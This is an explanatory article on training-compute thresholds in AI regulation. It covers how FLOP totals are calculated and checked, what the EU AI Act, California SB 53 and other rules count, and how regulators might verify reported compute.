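# Training compute thresholds and compute accounting as targets for governing AI

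## What training compute is and how rules use it

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs now take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros). Developers use the figure to plan and budget their runs, and since 2023 governments have also used it to decide which models should face special rules. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10²⁶.

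Regulators must decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do, and a count of training operations is available early. But the count measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the training produced. The main question about compute as a target for law is therefore whether a limit on the total constrains what training does to a model, or only how much computation it uses.

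### How a training run works

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed scheme, called the architecture, for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights in a loop. For a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds a batch of them to the model. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes an error, called the loss, which is large when the token that actually follows was given a low probability. It works backwards through the network to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*,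 normally ran this loop 250,000 times per model, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

Developers train models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. It produces a raw model that is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. One kind, fine-tuning, runs the same loop on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another, reinforcement learning, uses tasks instead of text. The model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), by then chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and helpful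 assistants.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining. But they cite 2023 estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

Training compute excludes inference, the everyday use of the finished model, during which its weights don't change. A single request takes very little compute, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can together take several orders of magnitude more than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal. The boundary between training and inference isn't entirely clear, because a model in reinforcement learning also has to run to produce the attempts it learns from.

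### Counting the operations

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. The two are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for both. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 of these chips for roughly a year, or 100,000 for about five weeks.

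Nobody has to watch the chips to get a total, because the size of the model and the amount of data nearly fix it. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. When the model processes a token, each weight multiplies some incoming number and the chip adds the result to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, from input to prediction, costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which finds the adjustments, costs about twice as much. At each layer of the network the software has to work out how the loss depends on that layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can carry on to the layer before. Each of these takes about as much multiplying as the forward pass did, which adds 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token, and for the whole run

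C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues' training schedule of 250,000 updates, at 512 × 1,024 tokens each, comes to 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Their largest model had 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters, so training it on that schedule takes 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a little over six weeks on one A100 at full speed. A model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as many tokens, would take ten thousand times as much compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the European threshold. Doubling the size of that model and halving its tokens would leave the total unchanged. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this as a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens within a given budget.

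The formula C ≈ 6ND is an approximation, and D must count tokens processed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives the formula for the standard case of one pass over the data, where that count equals the number of tokens in the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues had only about 23 billion tokens of text, so their usual schedule went through it nearly six times, and every pass counts toward D. The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the others in its passage, which grows with the length of the passage. This work hardly mattered for the 1,024-token passages Kaplan and colleagues used, but by their more detailed formula it equals the full 2N once a passage has twelve times as many tokens as the model's internal vectors have entries. For a model with vectors of 10,000 entries, that is a passage of 120,000 tokens.

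### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers care about C largely because it predicts loss. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute, model size or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which for compute is

L(C) = L₀ + A/Cᵅ

Here L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls. More compute lowers the loss predictably, but each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and measured an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude, which is why a developer can use small trial runs to forecast the loss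 of a very large one.

The scaling law is still only an observed regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the slope differs between experimental settings and that nothing guarantees the law will hold outside the conditions where it was measured. The law also assumes that compute is divided sensibly between parameters and tokens. A model too small for its data runs out of capacity, and a large one with too little data stays undertrained. Developers now depart from the best division on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run after training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained", meaning that they are smaller and have seen far more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the money.

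Regulators worry about a model's abilities rather than its loss. Abilities improve as loss falls, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. That may well be right mathematically, but it is little help to someone who has to predict when a model will start getting the sums right.

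Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, also rises over time as researchers improve architectures, training methods and data. To measure the gain, Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and the better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may help large models less, because those models have capacity to spare.

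In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had led the 2020 scaling study with Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models that fall below a fixed FLOP threshold therefore become more capable each year.

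### Three uses of a compute figure

Rules can use compute figures in three ways. A compute threshold triggers duties. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model for serious risks, but may continue to train and sell it. A compute ceiling prohibits training above a set amount of compute. A treaty with a ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP would make the same run illegal, regardless of what tests might have found. A compute share limits the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to one purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that uses 20% of its compute for research on AI capabilities instead of 66%.

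Dean and Larsen measure compute in GPU-hours (hours of use of an AI chip), adjusted for the type of chip. Calculating a share doesn't require a total in FLOP, only a consistent way to divide up the company's compute.

The harm from a badly set compute limit depends on its purpose. A testing threshold that is too low leads to some unnecessary testing, while a ceiling that is too low prevents a harmless model from being built. Heim and Koessler conclude that, in general, the cruder the metric, the lighter and more provisional the duties based on it should be.

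### The case for thresholds

They argue for thresholds on mostly practical grounds. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the design of the model or from records of chip use. Capability tests, by comparison, are numerous and contested, and they go out of date. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, since N and D are planning decisions and developers work out the cost of a run before committing millions of dollars to it. A regulator can therefore require precautions during the run, such as protecting the weights from theft, whereas capability tests require a model to test.

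Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used on its chips without seeing the training data or the model's design, which the customer most wants to keep secret. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because cost rises in proportion to compute. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, far more than most universities and start-ups can afford. They acknowledge that this protection weakens over time, because the compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

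They also argue that training compute is hard to game. A company loses little by training a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, but if it cuts training compute without improving its methods, it gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler knew that methods improve, but they regarded this as natural progress rather than evasion, and expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this was the weakest part of their case. A developer with good enough methods can now reach the frontier while staying below a compute threshold that, by Heim and Koessler's account, no model had officially crossed as of July 2024.

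Despite these advantages, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler proposed using a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that easily sets aside the great majority of models, leaving evaluators to examine the few that remain. The results of that examination, not the FLOP count, should determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer should be free to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU AI Act similarly lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

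### Aggregate and directional measures

Training compute and loss are aggregate measures. Each sums up a whole training run in a single number, which a filter can work with. A directional measure records which abilities or tendencies a run changes in a model, and whether each rises or falls.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can perform differently. In one experiment by Patel and Han, models with newer data scored higher than others trained with equal compute. But Patel and Han combined their ten benchmarks into one score, so the finding is about the models' overall capability, not their specific abilities.

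Training runs that use the same amount of compute can change models in different directions. Suppose a developer trains two copies of the same untrained 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens each, one mostly on computer code and the other mostly on biology papers and laboratory manuals. By C ≈ 6ND, both runs take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the formula depends on the number of tokens and not their content. A threshold or ceiling would therefore treat the runs identically, while a directional measure would show a large gain in programming for one model and in biology for the other. If the developer then fine-tuned both models on the same number of examples, teaching one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to comply with them, the compute would again be equal, but one model would become more likely to refuse and the other less likely.

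## Counting a run's compute and checking the count

The two models in the last example each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a figure calculated from only a parameter count and a token count. A developer can also calculate the total from the chips it used, and the two results often differ. In its July guidelines for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method, or any other that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

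### Counting from the model

The first method multiplies the operations per token by the number of tokens, which gives C ≈ 6ND for an ordinary language model. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. N must then count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token takes about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model with 100 billion.

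Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest, for instance when they teach a finished language model to read images. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), counts four operations per token for a frozen parameter instead of six, because the software doesn't have to calculate an adjustment for it.

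They also checked how much the 6ND formula undercounts by ignoring the work of relating tokens to one another. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, 6ND gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed calculation only when training mainly uses passages of more than 100,000 tokens, or when a count based on the chips differs greatly from the 6ND result.

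This method lets a developer calculate the compute used in each stage of training separately. An outsider can't use it without knowing the model's design and the size of its dataset, and developers often keep both secret.

### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. The rest of the time, the chips are waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

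Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia's H100 chips, at 34% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, and the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in its own examples. One chip therefore contributes

(9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

and the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹), or about 38,000 chips.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, put the figure at around 60,000 for the same chip, duration and utilisation. They don't state the peak speed they assumed, but their figure implies about 630 trillion FLOP/s. A chip has several peak speeds because it works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, and so the work each chip does in 90 days.

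| Assumed peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|
| 630 (implied by Heim and colleagues) | 60,000 |
| 989 (16-bit numbers) | 38,000 |
| 1,978 (8-bit numbers, at twice the 16-bit speed) | 19,000 |

An auditor who starts from a known cluster has the same problem in reverse. If 60,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 34% of peak, they performed 10²⁶ FLOP at the lowest of these peaks and 1.6 × 10²⁶ at the middle one, so the auditor has to know which number format the run used. Where two formats shared the same chips and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the faster one, which risks an overcount.

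The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its number format. This is defensible for common formats, since models trained with equal numbers of 16-bit and 32-bit operations perform almost equally well. The rule is harder to apply to experimental designs such as BitNet, which stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most of the multiplication with addition. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for such designs. But they get that number by comparing the energy the two kinds of arithmetic use, so a regulator who adopted it would be measuring energy use instead of counting operations.

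Utilisation affects the estimate as much as peak speed does. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same 90-day run needs about 65,000 chips at 20% utilisation and 22,000 at 60%. Utilisation is also hard to verify. The usual measure divides the tokens a cluster processes each second by the number it could process at peak speed, given the model's design. A developer who puts this figure into the chip formula gets 6ND back, so the two methods agree even if the parameter count is wrong. An independent check has to take utilisation from another source, such as the activity counters on the chips.

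Those counters have their own upward bias. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. The counters record both calculations, while the European Commission lets developers leave out the recalculation.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both results and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), although an annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean. The Commission asks for only one estimate. If the counts differ by a factor of 1.4 and a developer reports the lower one, the higher one falls outside the permitted 30% margin. This doesn't matter for a run at three times the threshold, but the margin can determine whether a run close to the threshold is counted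 as reaching it, because a report of 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is consistent with a true total of 10²⁵.

### What belongs in the total

The choice of which work to count can matter more than the counting method. The preamble to the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as including "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission expanded this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also listed exceptions and warned that the list may change.

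The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test than the Commission's. An operation counts if it directly updates the weights of the final model, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They built on *Measuring Training Compute*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. The Forum prefers thresholds based on capabilities but accepts compute as a proxy until capability thresholds mature.

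| Does it count? | European Commission | California Legislature | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No mention | Only if the data depend on the model in training |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No mention | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No | No mention | No |
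| Training a reward model | No | No mention | Usually not |
| Failed experiments | No | No mention | No |
| Training an earlier model that the new one builds on | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with limits on adding several together |

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts can take far more compute than training on them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the games were useful only to the version of the program that played them. The Commission's general rule also includes it, as does the most natural reading of the California wording.

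Synthetic data is training material written by a model. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including operations spent on discarded samples. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. Public synthetic data is exempt, since developers may have no way to tell it from other public text.

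Erben and colleagues would exempt any synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they admit that the Act's preamble suggests otherwise. They worry that two companies could train on the same material and report different totals because one generated it and the other bought it. A developer that generates data through another company's paid service usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has or what chips it runs on, so it has to guess how much compute was used.

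Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In strict distillation, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. The research group Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Under the Commission's rules, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. This makes sense because a teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its whole training to each student's total would count the same operations dozens of times. But excluding the teacher makes the student's total much smaller than the compute used in the whole process that produced it.

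The European Commission's exemption for training reward models is harder to defend, because that training plainly contributes to the final model's capabilities. A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and so determines what that model learns. To build one, a laboratory may have to generate and grade millions of responses.

Failed experiments are exempt on the grounds that they improve the model only through what researchers learn from them. A company may therefore use more compute on trial runs than on the final run and report only the final run.

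The rules differ most over models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, using 10²⁵ FLOP for each, and joins them into one mixture of experts. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute behind the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵, because joining ten similar models doesn't make the result ten times as capable. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule, but saw no evidence of anyone doing so.

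California's SB 53 has a different gap, because it defines a frontier model by its total compute, including the original run, but a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train one. On a plain reading, a company that buys a 10²⁶-FLOP model and fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute would own a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

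### Epoch AI's objection to adding it all up

Even a count that included exactly the right operations would treat them all as equal. In a 2025 critique written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argued that this is the deeper problem, because compute used for different kinds of training yields very different gains.

Its main example is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its successor o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, scored 77%. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argued that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. But o1 also used more inference compute by spending longer on each question,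 so the extra training may not explain the whole gain. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a better-documented case. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

A regulator could in principle give reasoning training more weight than pretraining. But nobody knows what the weight should be, and it probably depends on how good the pretrained model and the reward model are. Epoch AI says the research to settle this doesn't exist yet.

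Its other objections concern work that the count leaves out. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on such data, took about 25% of the pretraining budget. Models now also filter and rewrite training text and build practice tasks for other models, including the tools and marking schemes. Tools such as web search and coding environments improve a finished model without further training.

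The European rules address part of this criticism by counting private synthetic data. They don't address the rest, and the Commission deliberately left out teacher and reward models. Epoch AI would still use compute, as Heim and Koessler would, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. That position supports a testing threshold better than a ceiling on compute.

### A worked total

A hypothetical case shows how these choices affect the count. A developer pretrains a 100-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text generated by a 500-billion-parameter teacher model. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes 2N operations, compared with 6N for training on one.

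| Work | Calculation | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Running total (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.3 × 10¹³) | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × (4 × 10¹²) | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Training on the attempts | 6 × 10¹¹ × (4 × 10¹²) | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Generating synthetic text | 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² | 1.0 | 12.0 |

Pretraining alone falls 22% short of the European threshold. The full count, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, passes it.

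Small changes to the example can change the total substantially. If the synthetic text were public, the compute used to generate it would not count, and the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best one trillion, generation alone would take 10²⁵ FLOP and the total would rise to 2.1 × 10²⁵, even though the student trained on the same number of tokens. If the teacher had also trained on 13 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the student's entire count, but none of that compute would be included in the student's total.

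### Checking the developer's records

A regulator's first evidence is the developer's paperwork. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute and time a model took to train and the energy it used. The European Commission also expects them to record their method, assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand this information and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

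Good records let a regulator confirm that the reported total fits the model's design, the number of chips, the length of the run and the electricity bill. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two counting methods as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer could therefore understate a total by a factor of three and stay well inside that limit. Consistent records also cannot prove that the run happened as described, or that the developer has declared every run.

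They also suggest looking for models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict. This check was more useful when methods changed slowly. Now that Anthropic has trained some of the most advanced models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a surprisingly good result may simply mean the developer has better algorithms.

Regulators still depend heavily on this paperwork. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute. The survey covers 20 possible mechanisms and rates the readiness of each from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

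### What cloud companies can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer rents, of what type and for how long, for billing. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Many providers also collect data on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari rates such records as deployable now.

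Billing records give a theoretical count, which is the most operations the rented chips could have performed at an assumed utilisation. Data from the chips and the network give an estimate of how many operations the chips actually performed. Assigning operations to a particular training run is harder because it requires sorting the customer's workloads by type.

For many purposes, nobody needs to sort a customer's workloads by type. The customer's total compute includes experiments, training and everyday use of finished models, so no single run can exceed it. For example, a customer with 10,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed with no waiting could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

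That is below 10²⁶, so the regulator can rule out a 16-bit run of that size on those chips without further information.

If the bound is below the threshold, it rules out a training run above the threshold. A higher bound shows only that such a run was possible, since a company with four times as many chips might have trained one enormous model or a hundred small ones. The calculation also has to use the fastest number format the chips support. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same 10,000 chips could in theory reach 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would no longer rule out a run above the threshold.

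The cloud record also covers only work done on that company's chips, whereas the legal total may include more. In the worked example, the teacher model could have generated its trillion tokens in another company's data centre. If a developer starts from an existing model, someone else may have used the compute to train that model years earlier. To compare a cloud record with a legal threshold, a regulator has to find these amounts in other sources and add them.

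Developers who use several providers, or their own data centres, create a similar gap. No single provider sees all the compute they use, and some of the largest developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider or work closely with it. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total, since a very high rate can reveal capacity for a large run even when one provider's total stays below the threshold. Jurisdiction limits the European Union in particular, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission would need other governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer their cloud records as proof.

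### Reports from the chips themselves

A chip that kept its own trustworthy count would remove much of this dependence on companies. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and network traffic. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the count. They could still support domestic rules where companies cooperate.

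Stronger designs have been proposed but not built. One would place a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor everything going in and out, keep a running count, and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the enclosure. The effect on the chip's speed is unknown. Ansari classifies such metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

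Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement about what ran there. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's version on the H100 did not work across several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of them.

Another approach is for the developer to save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector picks two copies, repeats the training between them on trusted machines and checks that it leads from the first to the second. This could confirm that a declared run took place and roughly how much compute it used, but it can't reveal an undeclared run. It also needs further research before a regulator could rely on it.

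### Inspection and undeclared chips

Without any new technology, inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, identify their models, read the power meters and compare the results with what the owner declared. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A chip count shows only how much computing the chips could do, so inspectors need activity records to establish what the chips did between visits.

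*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a much stricter system for an international treaty. Every AI chip would sit in a monitored facility, with on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, independent measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If inspectors remained unsure what some chips were doing, they could have those chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for chips inside the system, but they set aside the considerable legal, commercial and political obstacles.

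They are less confident about chips outside it. One public catalogue had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government with access to sales records and intelligence could locate more, since the catalogue covered only large sites and researchers had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

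Large data centres are easy to find because of their cooling equipment and power demand. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. A lower compute limit is therefore harder to enforce. On the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 38,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 3,800. A treaty with the lower limit would have to account for much smaller groups of chips, which many more organisations could afford.

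## Choosing the threshold and keeping it current

The compute limits in force or under discussion in December 2026 range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They differ partly because some only require tests and reports while others would forbid the training run, and partly because they were drafted at different times. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, its threshold of 10²⁶ exceeded the training compute of every model then known. Two months later, EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably already passed.

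California used the American figure in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Two treaty proposals would cap training compute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, chose 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

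| Rule or proposal | FLOP | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developer reports the run and its safety test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer notifies the Commission, assesses and reduces serious risks, reports incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer publishes a transparency report and reports critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
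| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Framework similar to SB 53 | Transparency, safety framework, incident reporting | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | Model counts as frontier and falls under safety rules | Circulating in Congress |
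| California AB 1 | 10²⁵ | SB 53's duties in stricter form, with evaluators embedded in the company | Introduced December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | 10²⁵, plus over $1 billion a year in research spending | Limits on compute for AI research | Introduced December 2026 |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Training forbidden | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Training forbidden | Proposal |

The executive order also had a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters expected those models to become dangerous at a much smaller scale. The EU AI Act and SB 53 don't adjust their thresholds for the type of training data.

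A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the bill yet.

### Which models to cover

A threshold that is too high leaves a dangerous model untested, and one that is too low burdens harmless models. The right balance depends on what the duties cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose a fraction p of the models trained with a given amount of compute would cause a disaster costing H. Suppose also that the duties would prevent a fraction r of that harm, at a cost of c per model. Covering those models is worthwhile if

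p × r × H > c

The threshold therefore belongs at the level of compute where p first exceeds c ÷ (r × H).

SB 53 targets disasters that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Suppose the harm from a disaster, H, is $1 billion, and transparency duties cost $1 million per model and prevent a tenth of that harm. The duties are worthwhile if p, the probability that a model causes such a disaster, exceeds 1%. Stricter duties that cost $20 million per model and prevent half the harm are worthwhile if p exceeds 4%.

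A ceiling deprives society of whatever the forbidden model would have been worth. If that is $5 billion, preventing a $1 billion disaster can't justify the ceiling, even when the model is certain to cause one. MIRI's case for 10²⁴ depends on a far larger H. It believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, a harm so large that even a very small p is enough to justify the ceiling.

These costs are only illustrative, and nobody has measured p. Even so, AB 1 looks odd under the formula because it makes the duties stricter and lowers the threshold. Stricter duties usually call for a higher threshold, unless they work much better or p has risen for models of a given size. Better training methods could well have raised p.

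### How many models cross a fixed threshold

Chips become cheaper and budgets grow, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) would have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). They also expected each year to add more models above these thresholds than the year before.

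They compared these fixed thresholds with one set relative to the largest run so far. If the rule covers every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed number of evaluators could plan for that number much more easily than for a caseload that might be 100 or 300 and keeps accelerating.

Such forecasts rest on outside estimates of how much compute developers use. Kaplan has since written that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ by 2028 than Kumar and Manning expected.

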